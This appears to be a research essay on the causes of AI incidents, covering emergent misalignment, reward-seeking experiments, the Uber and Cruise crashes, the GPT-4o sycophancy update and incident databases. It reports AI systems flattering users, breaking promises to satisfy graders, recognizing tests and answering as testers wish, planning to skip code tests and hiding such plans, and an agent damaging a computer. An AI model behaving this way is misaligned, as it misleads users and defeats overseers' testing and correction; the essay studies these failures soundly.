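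The size of the effect varies with the training data, the model and the test. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) gave three models fine-tuned on bad advice 168 unrelated prompts, eight times each. The share of misaligned answers was 26.8% after medical advice, 34.5% after financial advice and 27.3% after sports advice. *Position* (2026), which criticizes the evidence in this field, found that harmless data could also produce a small effect. Models gave misaligned answers 5.9% of the time after fine-tuning on unusual tastes in art and 4.5% of the time after fine-tuning on scatological preferences. An earlier study reported 4.0% after training on deliberately bad code. Low rates are therefore poor evidence that a model has learned anything specifically malicious.

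Most explanations so far concern *personas*, or characters a model learned to imitate from its original training text. Wang and colleagues looked for features that became more active after the bad training, steered the 1,000 most promising, and kept the ten that controlled misalignment most strongly. One of these, which they named the "toxic persona" feature, was active in every misaligned model they examined. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better.

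Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found comparable features in four other models. Steering a single feature produced misalignment rates of up to 62%. They searched a million web documents for text related to these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) lists several more studies that reached similar conclusions by different methods.

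Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, argue that the effects of bad training spread to prompts the model already represented as similar to the training data, and they reject the persona account. They measured how far 822 prompts lay from the bad training data in the original model's activations, then fine-tuned the model and scored its answers for "evilness". Across 12 combinations of model and data, the average correlation between distance and evilness was −0.73, so prompts closer to the training data tended to draw more evil answers.

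That figure probably overstates how well anyone could forecast a new case. The researchers averaged the scores over groups of up to 20 prompts, which hides the variation between individual prompts, and reported the correlation from the layer of each model where it was strongest. But they found the correlation in many layers, and the models showed almost none before the bad training.

Their evidence against a universal "misalignment direction" is stronger. In the model Olmo, training on medical advice and on financial advice shifted the activations in similar directions, with a similarity of 0.77 (1 means identical and 0 means unrelated). For medical advice and insecure code, the similarity was −0.04. Removing the direction found with insecure code made the model trained on medical advice more misaligned. This does not rule out the persona features, because two kinds of training might strengthen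 the same feature while changing much else. But a company could not safely assume that a correction for one kind of bad data would work for another.

Betley, who discovered the effect, suspects that the field lacks the right concepts for such questions. *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns* (Betley, 2026) argues that the current language for describing these models is probably holding back the science of alignment, which tries to make AI systems behave as people intend.

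In emergent misalignment, a model fine-tuned on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, starts to misbehave in unrelated ways. This meets most of the criteria for a gap in knowledge, because existing theory gave no reason to expect it and researchers needed new experiments to understand it. But they studied it in the laboratory, not after an accident. If a company had fine-tuned a support chatbot on flawed code in 2024 and the chatbot had then given customers dangerous advice, the cause would have been a gap in knowledge, whereas a company that did so now would have overlooked published work.

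The company could also fix the model without waiting for researchers to agree on an explanation. After training on insecure code made a model misaligned, Wang and colleagues removed the misalignment by training it on about 200 harmless examples. Similarly, Arup's dampers stopped the Millennium Bridge from swaying, even though the firm was wrong about why pedestrians made it sway.

### Reward-seeking: a known worry, then a measurement, then a theory

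In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, an automatic grader scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely. A model trained this way might learn to pursue what the grader rewards instead of what its developers want. Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, call this *reward-seeking*. It is hard to detect because, whenever the grader rewards what the developers want, a reward-seeking model behaves identically to one that pursues what they want.

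They separated the two by fine-tuning copies of the same model on invented articles and memos. One set described a grader that rewarded finishing the task and company leaders who valued honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. The researchers then gave each copy a coding task that it could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. They used early and late versions of OpenAI's o3, saved during a training run without safety training.

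| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the documents described a grader that rewards finishing | Broke the promise when they described a grader that rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version depended much more on what the documents attributed to the grader. The method also gave the right answer on models that the researchers had deliberately trained to please a grader, users or company leadership. However, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried the experiment on the open model Olmo 3 before and after reinforcement learning and did not find the effect. One negative result does not refute the o3 result, but it shows that reinforcement learning does not always produce reward-seeking.

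Researchers saw reward-seeking in practice before there were mathematical theories of it. *Physics of RL*, a forum post, was a response to it. In the post's model, an attempt either uses tricks specific to one task or reasons about the grader, and each approach improves with use. Reasoning about the grader can help on many tasks, so it tends to dominate as training becomes more varied. The model assumes, among other things, that practice at one approach never helps the other, which its author considers unrealistic. In December 2026, Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduced a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common, and tested it on several training setups.

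A related theory applies an equation from evolutionary biology. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, consider traits that are visible in a model's answers, such as agreeing with the user. For these, one training step changes the average level of the trait, *T*, by:

Δ*T* = Cov(*ω*, *s*)

Here *s* is how strongly an answer shows the trait, and *ω* is the factor by which the step multiplies that answer's probability. The covariance, Cov, is positive when answers that show the trait gain more probability than the others. If 40% of answers agree with the user and one step makes each of them 1.2 times as likely, agreement rises to 48%, even if the grader never looked for it.

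Soubki and colleagues tested this by training a small model on multiple-choice arithmetic questions that included someone's suggested answer, rewarding only correct answers. When at least half of the suggestions were right during training, the trained models followed almost every wrong suggestion in a separate test. The researchers propose that the same process explains emergent misalignment, but this experiment was about sycophancy. Their equation also needs the model's probabilities after each step, so it is more useful for explaining a change than for predicting one.

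Reward-seeking is a weaker candidate for a mechanism gap than emergent misalignment, because some specialists had described the danger before anyone measured it. Ajeya Cotra (2022) and Joe Carlsmith (2023) both discussed models that pursue reward itself, but they could not predict which training runs would produce such models. Nobody has yet shown that the newer theories can predict this either.

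### Surprises in new systems and ways to contain them

Downer's theory of epistemic accidents gives the opacity argument some support. Writing about bombs and bacteria, Downer warns that with new hazardous technologies, "no amount of scrutiny or oversight will ever fully shield us" from accidental catastrophe. AI systems lack the long service record that helped make airliners safe. Companies often replace their models within months, and lessons from one model may not apply to the next. Before 2025, an engineer could reasonably have believed that training a model to write bad code would affect only its code.

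Nancy Leveson's work on the Therac-25 supports the more hopeful view that engineers can contain a hazard without explaining every fault that might cause it. The Therac-20's protective circuits did this. For an AI agent, a model that acts through tools such as a browser or an email account, the equivalent might be software that blocks any payment a person hasn't approved. It would stop an unauthorized payment whether the cause was a planted instruction, emergent misalignment or something nobody has discovered.

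Leveson's approach works less well when the harm comes from the text a model produces. In the Therac machines, a circuit could detect a dangerous combination of beam and turntable settings. Harmful medical advice looks much like good medical advice, so a filter has to judge the content and can make mistakes.

Reward-seeking also complicates safety testing, because safety tests are graded too. A model that adapts its behavior to its grader may do well in the test and behave differently when nobody is scoring it. Højmark and colleagues found examples in which models recognized a test of reward-seeking and chose the answer that the testers seemed to want. Engineers can add a missing condition such as salt air to a fatigue test, but it is much harder to design a test that a model cannot recognize as a test. Limits on what a model can do are therefore safer than limits that depend on its test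 results.

Downer is probably right that new AI systems will keep surprising their makers, and Leveson is probably right that many of those surprises need not hurt anyone. Neither view makes every AI incident a mechanism gap. An incident is one only if nobody had described the kind of behavior specifically enough for a developer or user to act on it. In other incidents, opacity limits how precisely people can predict the behavior or trace its cause afterward. That uncertainty is a reason for wider safety margins, but it does not excuse a company that ignored a documented tendency.

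## What detailed reports on AI incidents found

Outsiders need a company's records to tell whether it ignored a documented danger, and companies usually keep those records private. For a few AI incidents, investigators or the companies have published enough to show who knew what, and when. The fullest of these accounts is about a death in 2018.

### The Uber test car in Tempe, 2018

On the night of March 18, 2018, a 49-year-old woman was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, about 380 feet from the nearest crosswalk. A Volvo running Uber's experimental self-driving software hit her at 39 mph, and she died at the scene. An operator sat in the driver's seat to take over if the software failed.

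Cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light, detected an object. The software then classified it as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other", and assigned it a likely goal, such as following its lane. It predicted a path from that goal and the object's earlier positions. But whenever the classification changed, the software discarded the earlier positions, so it could treat someone halfway across the road as a new, stationary object.

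The timeline below comes from the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the next lane |
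| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, with a collision imminent |

Uber had not included crossing the road away from a crosswalk among a pedestrian's possible goals. That omission alone might not have killed the woman, because the software could still predict such a crossing from a person's movements if it kept classifying them as a pedestrian. But it never classified her as one. The NTSB does not explain why the classification kept changing, and the cause may lie in parts of the software that nobody could easily interpret. Uber's engineers did not need to know the cause to make the software keep a record of where an object had been.

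Uber's braking rules made matters worse. Because Uber worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently, the software waited one second before braking hard in an emergency, and it did not alert the operator during that second. It then braked hard only if doing so could still prevent the collision. Otherwise, it sounded an alarm and slowed the car gently.

The software also limited how quickly braking force could build up. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that if only the one-second delay had been removed, the car would still have been going more than 30 mph at impact. With the faster build-up that Uber later allowed, the speed would have been in the low 20s.

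Volvo had equipped the car with its own emergency braking, but Uber's system switched it off because the two companies' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not choose between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements, assuming perfect sensors. Its system avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. After the crash, Uber changed its radar frequency and worked out with Volvo which system should take priority, so the conflict could have been solved earlier.

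The operator was streaming a television show on a phone. She looked down toward it for 34% of the time the car was moving, and looked up only about a second before impact. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react.

Uber had reason to expect nearly all of this:

- **Pedestrians:** Operators had met people crossing away from crosswalks, and Uber used motorized dummies to train them for it. Its cars had driven this route about 50,000 times.
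- **Phones:** Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber caught 18 operators breaking its phone rule and fired nine of them. It still rarely checked the video from the cameras that filmed its operators.
- **Attention:** Researchers had long known that people are bad at watching a machine that seldom fails. About five months before the crash, Uber nevertheless went from two operators per car to one, which allowed it to test more cars.
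- **Oversight:** Uber's self-driving group had more than 1,000 employees but no safety division and no formal safety plan.

The death was therefore an organizational failure, mainly of process. The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause. It listed Uber's safety culture as a contributing factor, along with weak oversight by Arizona and the pedestrian's actions, which drugs may have affected. That ranking is debatable because Uber's final safeguard was an operator monitoring the automation, a task people were known to do badly, and Uber had removed the second employee who might have noticed the distraction.

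Uber went back to two operators, installed a camera that sounded a chime when the driver looked away, and created a safety department. It also changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions and to brake hard even when that could only soften an impact. In Uber's own simulation, a version from September 2018 began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided the woman. But engineers had worked on that version knowing exactly how this crash happened, so the result is weak evidence of how the software would handle a different crash.

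### The Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco, 2023

On October 2, 2023, a human-driven Nissan hit a woman in San Francisco and threw her in front of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a company mostly owned by General Motors. The taxi ran over her, stopped, then drove on for about 20 feet with her underneath. She survived with serious injuries. Cruise hired the engineering consultancy Exponent to examine what the taxi had done, and Cruise and General Motors hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to examine how Cruise had dealt with regulators. Cruise (2024) published both reports, with parts of Exponent's blacked out.

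Exponent did not blame the car for the first impact, concluding that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit the woman too. The software had tracked both her and the Nissan, but it had not accounted for the possibility that they might collide and that she might end up in the car's lane. To avoid her, the car would have had to start braking at least 0.78 seconds before impact, which was about when she landed in front of it. It started braking 0.25 seconds before impact.

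The dragging had a different explanation:

1. Just before impact, the lidar could see only the woman's raised leg, and the software lost track of her position.
2. The collision detector relied on that faulty position and registered an impact on the side of the car instead of the front.
3. For a side impact, the software was programmed to pull over out of traffic rather than make an emergency stop.
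4. The car was already in the outermost lane, but an error in its digital map meant that the software did not accept this as a place to stop.
5. The car moved off again and reached 7.7 mph.
6. One rear wheel turned out of step with the others. The software treated the mismatch as a vehicle fault and stopped the car.

The car therefore stopped because of an apparent wheel problem, not because it had detected a person underneath. A side camera had recorded the woman's feet and lower legs the whole time, but the software detected them only briefly and did not classify or track them. Exponent noted that an attentive human driver would have known of the impact and would not have driven on without checking.

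Understanding these steps required no new science. Sensors can miss things close to a car, and maps contain mistakes. Pulling over also had a sensible purpose, since a car stopped in traffic is a hazard. The dragging looks like a process failure, because safety reviewers could have asked what would happen if the car pulled over with someone trapped beneath it.

That verdict is less certain than the one on Uber, because neither report establishes whether anyone at Cruise had raised the question. Exponent's task did not include Cruise's overall safety systems or culture, and Quinn Emanuel left safety to engineers, so neither inquiry covered the most important evidence for classifying the accident. Cruise recalled 950 cars for a software update that November, according to ABC News' *US closes one of 2 probes into behavior of GM Cruise*.

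### What Cruise told its regulators

Quinn Emanuel gave much more detail on who knew of the dragging. A contractor at the scene saw a trail of blood and was told to bring in the phone holding the photographs instead of posting them in the usual company channel. The contractor thought this was to protect the woman's privacy. A 45-second video that showed the dragging was ready at 2:14 a.m., but Cruise's system did not notify anyone until 6:28. More than 100 employees, including some who briefed officials later that day, knew about the dragging before those meetings.

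Cruise's staff planned to play the video for officials and let it "speak for itself". In three of the meetings, a poor internet connection probably kept officials from seeing it clearly, and nobody from Cruise described the dragging aloud. Senior managers were preoccupied with early news stories that had wrongly blamed their car for the first collision, and one of them wrote that night that "we are under siege".

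Warnings at NASA had failed to reach the people at the top, but Cruise's senior managers had the information by morning and did not make sure that regulators received it. The company had a strong incentive to let this communication failure happen. The failure did not cause the woman's injuries, but it mattered for everyone else on the road, because Cruise's driverless cars kept running in California until the state suspended the company's permit on October 24.

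Quinn Emanuel interviewed 88 people, collected more than 205,000 documents and concluded that the evidence so far did not establish that the omission was intended to mislead. It did not interview the regulators, and it could not conclusively determine which video California's motor vehicle department had seen. In November 2024, however, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California announced in *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* that Cruise had accepted responsibility for a criminal charge. Cruise was charged with giving the federal road-safety agency, NHTSA, a false record with intent to "impede, obstruct, or influence" its investigation, and agreed to pay $500,000. NHTSA had already fined it $1.5 million for incomplete reporting, according to Transport Topics' *Cruise Admits to Falsifying Report Over 2023 Crash*.

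Cruise's written reports are the stronger evidence. A bad connection may explain why officials missed part of a video, but it does not explain why Cruise left the dragging out of the report it filed that afternoon, or why it did not correct the omission in another report ten days after the crash. Cruise is unlikely to have planned to hide the dragging permanently, since it had given NHTSA the full video on the first day, but that does not excuse the reports.

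Cruise said nine people left in December over its response, including leaders from its legal, government affairs and safety teams. Its chief executive had also left by the time it published the findings.

### OpenAI's flattering update, 2025

OpenAI released its April 2025 update to GPT-4o despite doubts among the staff who had tried it, according to the company's own account. The company finished releasing the update on April 25 and began withdrawing it three days later. The updated model flattered people, encouraged their anger and urged them toward impulsive actions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first statement on the problem. Willison (2025) called that statement "relatively thin" but compared the second, longer explanation to a good report on a computer outage.

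OpenAI's longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains that the company trains models with several reward signals, which score answers for qualities such as accuracy, safety and whether users like them. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main signal, which had been limiting flattery.

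An example with invented scores shows how that could happen:

| | Honest answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| Score from the main signal | 10 | 6 |
| Score from user feedback | 5 | 9 |
| Total if the main signal counts for 80% | 9.0 | 6.6 |
| Total if the main signal counts for 40% | 7.0 | 7.8 |

Neither signal has changed, but training now favors flattery. OpenAI has not published the real weights.

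Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good, and a small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. The user trial was a poor check on flattery because it measured approval partly through thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback that the new reward signal used. If people enjoy being flattered, both the training and the trial will reward flattery. Boeing's fatigue test, which left out salt air, had a similar weakness.

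Some of OpenAI's expert testers reported that the model felt "slightly off". Managers chose the favorable numbers over those impressions and released the update. OpenAI later said this was "the wrong call".

OpenAI's testers, like Thiokol's engineers before the Challenger launch, could not quantify their concern. Unlike the engineers, who had named the danger, the testers had not flagged flattery, and some were more worried about the model's tone and style. Their doubts were still a reason to look further.

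There is better evidence that OpenAI knew of the danger. It had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and some of its researchers were studying related behavior. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that the company's Model Spec, its published guidelines for model behavior, had "an entire section" against sycophancy. But nobody had added a test for sycophancy to the release process, so OpenAI had not checked whether the new model followed the rule.

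OpenAI's release of a sycophantic model was an organizational failure, partly of process and partly of authority. The safety tests that could block a release mostly concerned harm by malicious users, so a problem with the model's personality did not automatically block it. OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to treat such behavior as grounds for blocking a release, even when the evidence was a tester's judgment rather than a measurement.

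It is less clear why these changes had such a large effect together. OpenAI called its explanation an "early assessment" and did not report an experiment that removed the changes one at a time. Fortune reports that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator compared the model's hidden instructions before and after the withdrawal and pointed to differences as another possible cause of the flattery. But OpenAI had changed those instructions on April 27 to reduce the problem, so some of the differences may have been part of the fix.

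The incident is best classified as mixed, because it involved a small gap in knowledge about how the changes interacted and a larger failure to test for a known tendency. OpenAI investigated itself, and its account omits details an outsider would need to check this classification, including the trial's results, the number of testers who had doubts, the names or positions of the people who approved the release, and whether anyone was in a hurry.

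### Hidden instructions and agents with too much access

Other incidents are much less well documented. In May 2025, Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. Ezell and colleagues cite a company statement that someone had changed Grok's system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model, to require a specific response on a political topic. If that is correct, the added instruction explains the model's behavior, and the failure was in how xAI controlled changes to the prompt.

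In 2024 Buck Shlegeris described an AI agent that had remote access to a computer and altered the system until it was unusable. Restricting what a program may change is an old precaution, so this also looks like a process failure, although the evidence comes from a social media post. The prompt injection that worked on Microsoft's Copilot is harder to classify, because the public record does not show whether Microsoft's designers overlooked the published research on such attacks or knowingly accepted the risk.

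Ezell and colleagues argue that investigators of such incidents need the agent's activity logs, details of the tools it could use, and its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes down while working. With these, an investigator could tell whether an agent misread an instruction or never received it. In one evaluation, an OpenAI agent wrote in its reasoning that it planned to cheat by skipping tests of its code. However, researchers found that penalizing a model for writing down such plans can teach it to hide them while continuing to cheat, so these records can mislead investigators.

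### Why well-reported incidents are not a fair sample

| Incident | Who knew of the danger beforehand | Who investigated | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber, Tempe | The company and its operators | A government agency | Organizational failure |
| Cruise, the dragging | Unclear, though the hazard was foreseeable | A consultancy hired by Cruise | Probably organizational failure |
| Cruise, the reports | More than 100 employees knew the facts | A law firm hired by Cruise and its owner, then prosecutors | Organizational failure |
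| GPT-4o update | OpenAI knew the tendency but not how strong it would be | OpenAI | Mixed, mostly organizational |
| Grok, May 2025 | Whoever changed the instructions | xAI | Organizational failure |

None of the incidents in the table depended mainly on a process that nobody could have described. This is evidence against treating AI incidents as mysteries by default, but it does not show how often this is true of other incidents.

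The two most detailed investigations concern self-driving cars. Uber's one-second delay and Cruise's pullover rule were instructions that engineers had written and could read, so investigators could trace the harm to a human decision. A chatbot's harmful answer may not result from a written instruction. Investigating more such incidents as thoroughly might reveal more gaps in knowledge.

As with the Hyatt Regency, each firm that investigated Cruise found the kind of fault it had been hired to look for. Quinn Emanuel found disclosure failures, and Exponent found a misjudged impact and a faulty map.

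Companies also influence which incidents the public can study. In *When AI Fails, What Works*, Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026) collected 9,705 news articles about AI incidents, sorted the responses described in them, and had to add a category called "Avoidance & Denial" to an existing list. A company that denies a problem is unlikely to publish a careful history of it. Luu, who summarized the Quinn Emanuel report, argues that the conduct it condemns is normal in the technology industry, and that Cruise was probably more open than most large technology companies would have been. This is one observer's opinion, but it suggests Cruise may stand out mainly because regulators suspended its permit and it then opened its files.

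The selection of incidents could bias the findings in either direction. Companies may keep quiet about embarrassing management failures, which would make organizational causes look rarer than they are. They may also have little to publish when they cannot explain what a model did, which would hide gaps in knowledge. A fairer sample would include randomly chosen incidents, with the same access to internal records whether or not anyone was hurt.

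## What AI incident databases can say about causes

Public databases hold far more AI incidents than anyone has investigated in depth. Studies of these databases usually find that misuse and poor deployment outnumber technical faults. But none of the main classification schemes records whether anyone understood the failure before it happened, so the databases may not show whether most incidents come from organizational failures or from gaps in understanding of the mechanisms involved.

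### How a news story becomes an incident

On June 17, 2026, the AI Incident Database held 1,505 incidents and a similar collection, AIAAIC, held 2,249, according to *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026). The AI Incident Database accepts any "alleged harm or near harm event" involving an AI system, so it includes an entry on Uber's test cars running red lights. Anyone can submit a published report, and editors decide whether it describes a new incident. The database credits its lead editor, Daniel Atherton, with 902 new incidents and the next named contributor with 93, so one person's choice of news sources could noticeably affect what it contains.

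Editors also have to decide what counts as a single incident. In *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024) explain that some Tesla crashes have their own entries, while a single entry covers a federal investigation into more than a dozen fatal crashes. A chatbot that misleads thousands of people may appear only once. A percentage of incidents therefore can't be read as a percentage of injuries, or even of failures.

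The database depends on what journalists choose to cover. Its founding paper, *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (2020), acknowledges that the incidents with the most reports tend to be more damaging or sensational. *The Law of Stop* (2026) adds that nobody knows what share of all AI incidents the database captures. Companies seldom supply missing details. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) found a public response from a developer or deployer for only 5.8% of the incidents added since editors began tracking such responses in 2023.

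### What a "known" cause means

The database's scheme for technical causes is called Goals, Methods and Failures. Pittaras and McGregor (2022), in *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents*, designed it for cases in which outsiders do not know exactly what went wrong. An annotator with technical expertise works from what the news reports reveal to what they leave out:

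1. The annotator identifies the system's goal, such as translation, which the reports nearly always make clear.
2. The annotator looks up earlier incidents with the same goal and the technologies listed for them.
3. From these and from general expertise, the annotator infers which technology this system probably used.
4. The annotator then infers the technical cause in the same way, for example training data that underrepresented some groups of people.

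The annotator marks each label "known" if it almost certainly applies and "potential" if it probably applies. The annotator can also attach the supporting text and reasoning.

"Known" describes the annotator's confidence about the cause, not what engineers understood before the incident. An annotator could mark a cause "known" even if it had surprised everyone at the time, or mark a well-understood mistake "potential" because the company kept the details private. The most common "known" failure on the AI Incident Database's *GMF* page, with 68 incidents, is generalization failure, in which a system performs poorly on cases unlike its training data.

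In the first 41 incidents, 49% of the labels were "known" and 51% "potential". These figures include the labels for goals, which are the easiest to identify. The average incident had 1.20 labels for goals, 2.43 for technologies and 3.78 for causes. If every goal was "known", only about 39% of the technology and cause labels were. Annotators also consult the causes assigned to similar incidents, so their inferences are not independent and an early mistake can spread. They can, however, create a new label when they meet an unfamiliar kind of failure.

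The scheme covers only technical causes, so it has no category for a skipped test or an ignored complaint. It also suits deepfake scams poorly, because the technology in them often works as intended. By 2024, annotators had applied it to 188 of more than 750 incidents, according to Paeth and colleagues.

### How the categories shape the totals

*A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025) classifies 499 incidents involving systems that produce text, images, audio or video. Two researchers coded most of them independently and settled every disagreement by discussion. They could give an incident several labels. When a lawyer's filing cited court cases that a chatbot had invented, for example, they recorded both the chatbot's false output and the lawyer's failure to check it.

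In *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) built on this approach to study 1,331 incidents involving children, but they assigned each incident only one primary failure. Most of their cases came from an OECD monitor that automatically collects news stories.

| Study | Where the failure arose | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Use, including malicious use | 301 | 60% |
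| | Development and evaluation | 118 | 24% |
| | Design, mostly how developers collected and used data | 112 | 22% |
| | Release | 9 | 2% |
| Jiao and colleagues | Deployment and organization | 779 | 59% |
| | Misuse | 297 | 22% |
| | Model behavior | 196 | 15% |
| | Privacy and data handling | 59 | 4% |

Technical failures are a minority in both studies, but their share depends heavily on how the researchers defined them. Li and colleagues counted a system's failure to comply with "contextual norms" as a development problem. Jiao and colleagues put violations of contextual norms under deployment, where they accounted for 398 incidents, more than any other failure. The two definitions differ, but many cases could reasonably fit either category. When Snap's chatbot discussed adult topics with accounts registered to 13-year-olds, one could blame the model or the decision to offer it to users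 that young. Moving all 398 incidents to model behavior would raise that category from 15% to 45% and reduce deployment from 59% to 29%.

Allowing only one label also hides how failures combine. At a school near Baltimore, an AI weapons detector mistook a student's bag of chips for a gun, and armed police handcuffed the student. Jiao and colleagues coded this as a reliability failure, although they considered the model's error ordinary and blamed the school's procedure for the severity of the outcome. Nobody had to confirm the alarm before the police responded, so the incident was an organizational failure by the definitions used earlier.

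The coders in that study agreed only moderately about failures. On a sample of 150 incidents they scored 0.67, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The usual threshold for firm conclusions is 0.80, so the researchers treat these results as provisional. Some of the disagreement would not change the totals in the table, because coders often confused two labels within the same broad category, such as improper and malicious use.

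The choice of incidents affects the findings as much as the choice of labels. Li and colleagues found malicious use in 198 of their cases, while an earlier study of 639 incidents involving all kinds of AI found that most harm was not malicious. They attribute the difference to generative AI, which is plausible because many of their cases involved deepfakes, but the earlier study also used language models for coding.

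At the opposite extreme, *Compound AI System Reliability* (2026) attributes all 150 of its incidents to technical causes. It sorts failures by the component where they began, so it could hardly have found any other kind of cause. Most of the cases came from open-source projects' issue trackers and post-mortems, where engineers write about bugs. Many of the faults, though technical, were already familiar, such as a program that retries a request forever or a slow service that makes others time out.

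### Did the developers know?

Gao, Zahedi and colleagues (2025), in *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer*, came closer to examining what people knew. They interviewed 16 developers who build software on existing models, surveyed another 86 people, and compared the developers' concerns with 874 incidents from the AI Incident Database. They defined an AI failure as unintended, incorrect or unsafe behavior by an AI component that causes direct harm. The comparison could therefore include a manager's mistake only if it affected how the component behaved.

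The developers surveyed were generally well aware of possible failures but often took inadequate precautions, especially when preparing a project and choosing a model. This suggests that organizational failure is a bigger problem than ignorance. But the survey asked them to rate failures that the researchers had already described, so it does not show that they would have thought of those failures unprompted. If incidents reveal a danger that developers never mention, researchers may not yet understand its mechanism, or developers may not have absorbed what is already known.

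Popchanovska and colleagues used a language model, GPT-5-mini, to assign 23,994 labels to the responses to AI incidents reported in 6,893 news articles. They concluded that systemic AI failures "rarely arise from isolated technical defects". That may be true, but the labels are little evidence of why the incidents happened, because a company may withdraw a product whatever made it fail.

### Can language models do the sorting?

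MIT's AI Incident Tracker uses language models to classify the cases in the AI Incident Database. Its causal scheme records whether a person or an AI system caused the harm, whether the harm was intentional, and whether it arose before or after deployment. None of these categories would identify a mechanism gap.

For MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two expert reviewers and eight models classified the same 10 incidents. The reviewers worked separately, then discussed their differences and agreed on final answers. On causes, each model matched the final answers more often than the reviewers had originally matched each other.

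That standard is easier to meet than it seems, because the reviewers wrote the final answers. Suppose, using invented figures, that they initially agreed on 70% of the answers and settled each disagreement by adopting one reviewer's answer. Each reviewer would match 85% of the final answers on average. A model that matched 75% would exceed the 70% agreement rate but still do worse than the average reviewer.

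The reviewers also disagreed considerably about matters other than causes. On a scale similar to the one used for the child-related incidents, their agreement was 0.31 on the severity of the harm and 0.56 on the level of risk under EU law. These scores are imprecise because they cover only 10 incidents, but they suggest that a database should not rely on a single reader, whether human or machine.

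Even perfect agreement would not show that the coding was right. MIT told its reviewers to use only the incident reports, so both would miss anything the company had kept private. *The Law of Stop* rechecked 24 incidents that two models had coded alike, choosing harder and more serious cases, and changed the coding of five.

### The evidence that an investigator needs

Ezell and colleagues start from possible causes and work out which records could confirm or rule out each one. They treat an incident involving an AI agent as the end of a chain of causes, an idea they take from human-factors methods such as HFACS.

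| Kind of factor | What may have gone wrong | Useful evidence |
|---|---|---|
| System | Training data, training method, system prompt, or the code that connects the model to its tools | Training details, the system prompt, and access to the system itself |
| Context | An unclear task, a missing or insecure tool, or false or malicious information | The user's prompt, the agent's permissions, tool errors, and the pages or emails it read |
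| Cognitive error | The agent overlooked something, misunderstood it, made a poor decision or carried out its decision badly | Activity logs, including the agent's written reasoning |

One of their examples is a customer-support agent that normally looks up a customer's past orders before giving advice. If it gave a customer generic advice that did not fit, someone reading only the conversation might conclude that the agent reasoned badly. The activity log might show that the order system had rejected the agent's request because it had already received too many. The system prompt could show whether the developer had told the agent to admit when it could not see the orders. With these records, an investigator could trace more of the failure to decisions made by the people who set up the agent.

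This framework could accommodate a mechanism gap better than most databases, because it lets investigators add system factors that aren't already listed. But unlike HFACS, it has no separate level for management. To find out whether a company ignored a known danger, investigators would also need dated test results and staff warnings. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) similarly argues that companies should preserve the organizational context of an incident, including their assumptions about risk and how decisions were approved.

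### What companies have to report

The EU AI Act defines a "serious incident" by its result, such as a death, serious damage to property or a breach of fundamental rights. The AI system must have led to the harm "directly or indirectly", but an incident can qualify without an explanation of why the system failed. According to Sidhu and colleagues, Article 73 gives companies two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 days for a death and 15 days for other serious incidents. Reports written that quickly can contain little more than a first guess at the cause. The NTSB did not publish its findings on the Uber crash until the year after the crash.

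The third draft of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI went further, asking companies to describe the "chain of events" and carry out a "root cause analysis". Ezell and colleagues point out that the EU had not explained how to do this analysis or what information to use. Without a rule for when to stop tracing causes back, companies could end their analyses at very different points.

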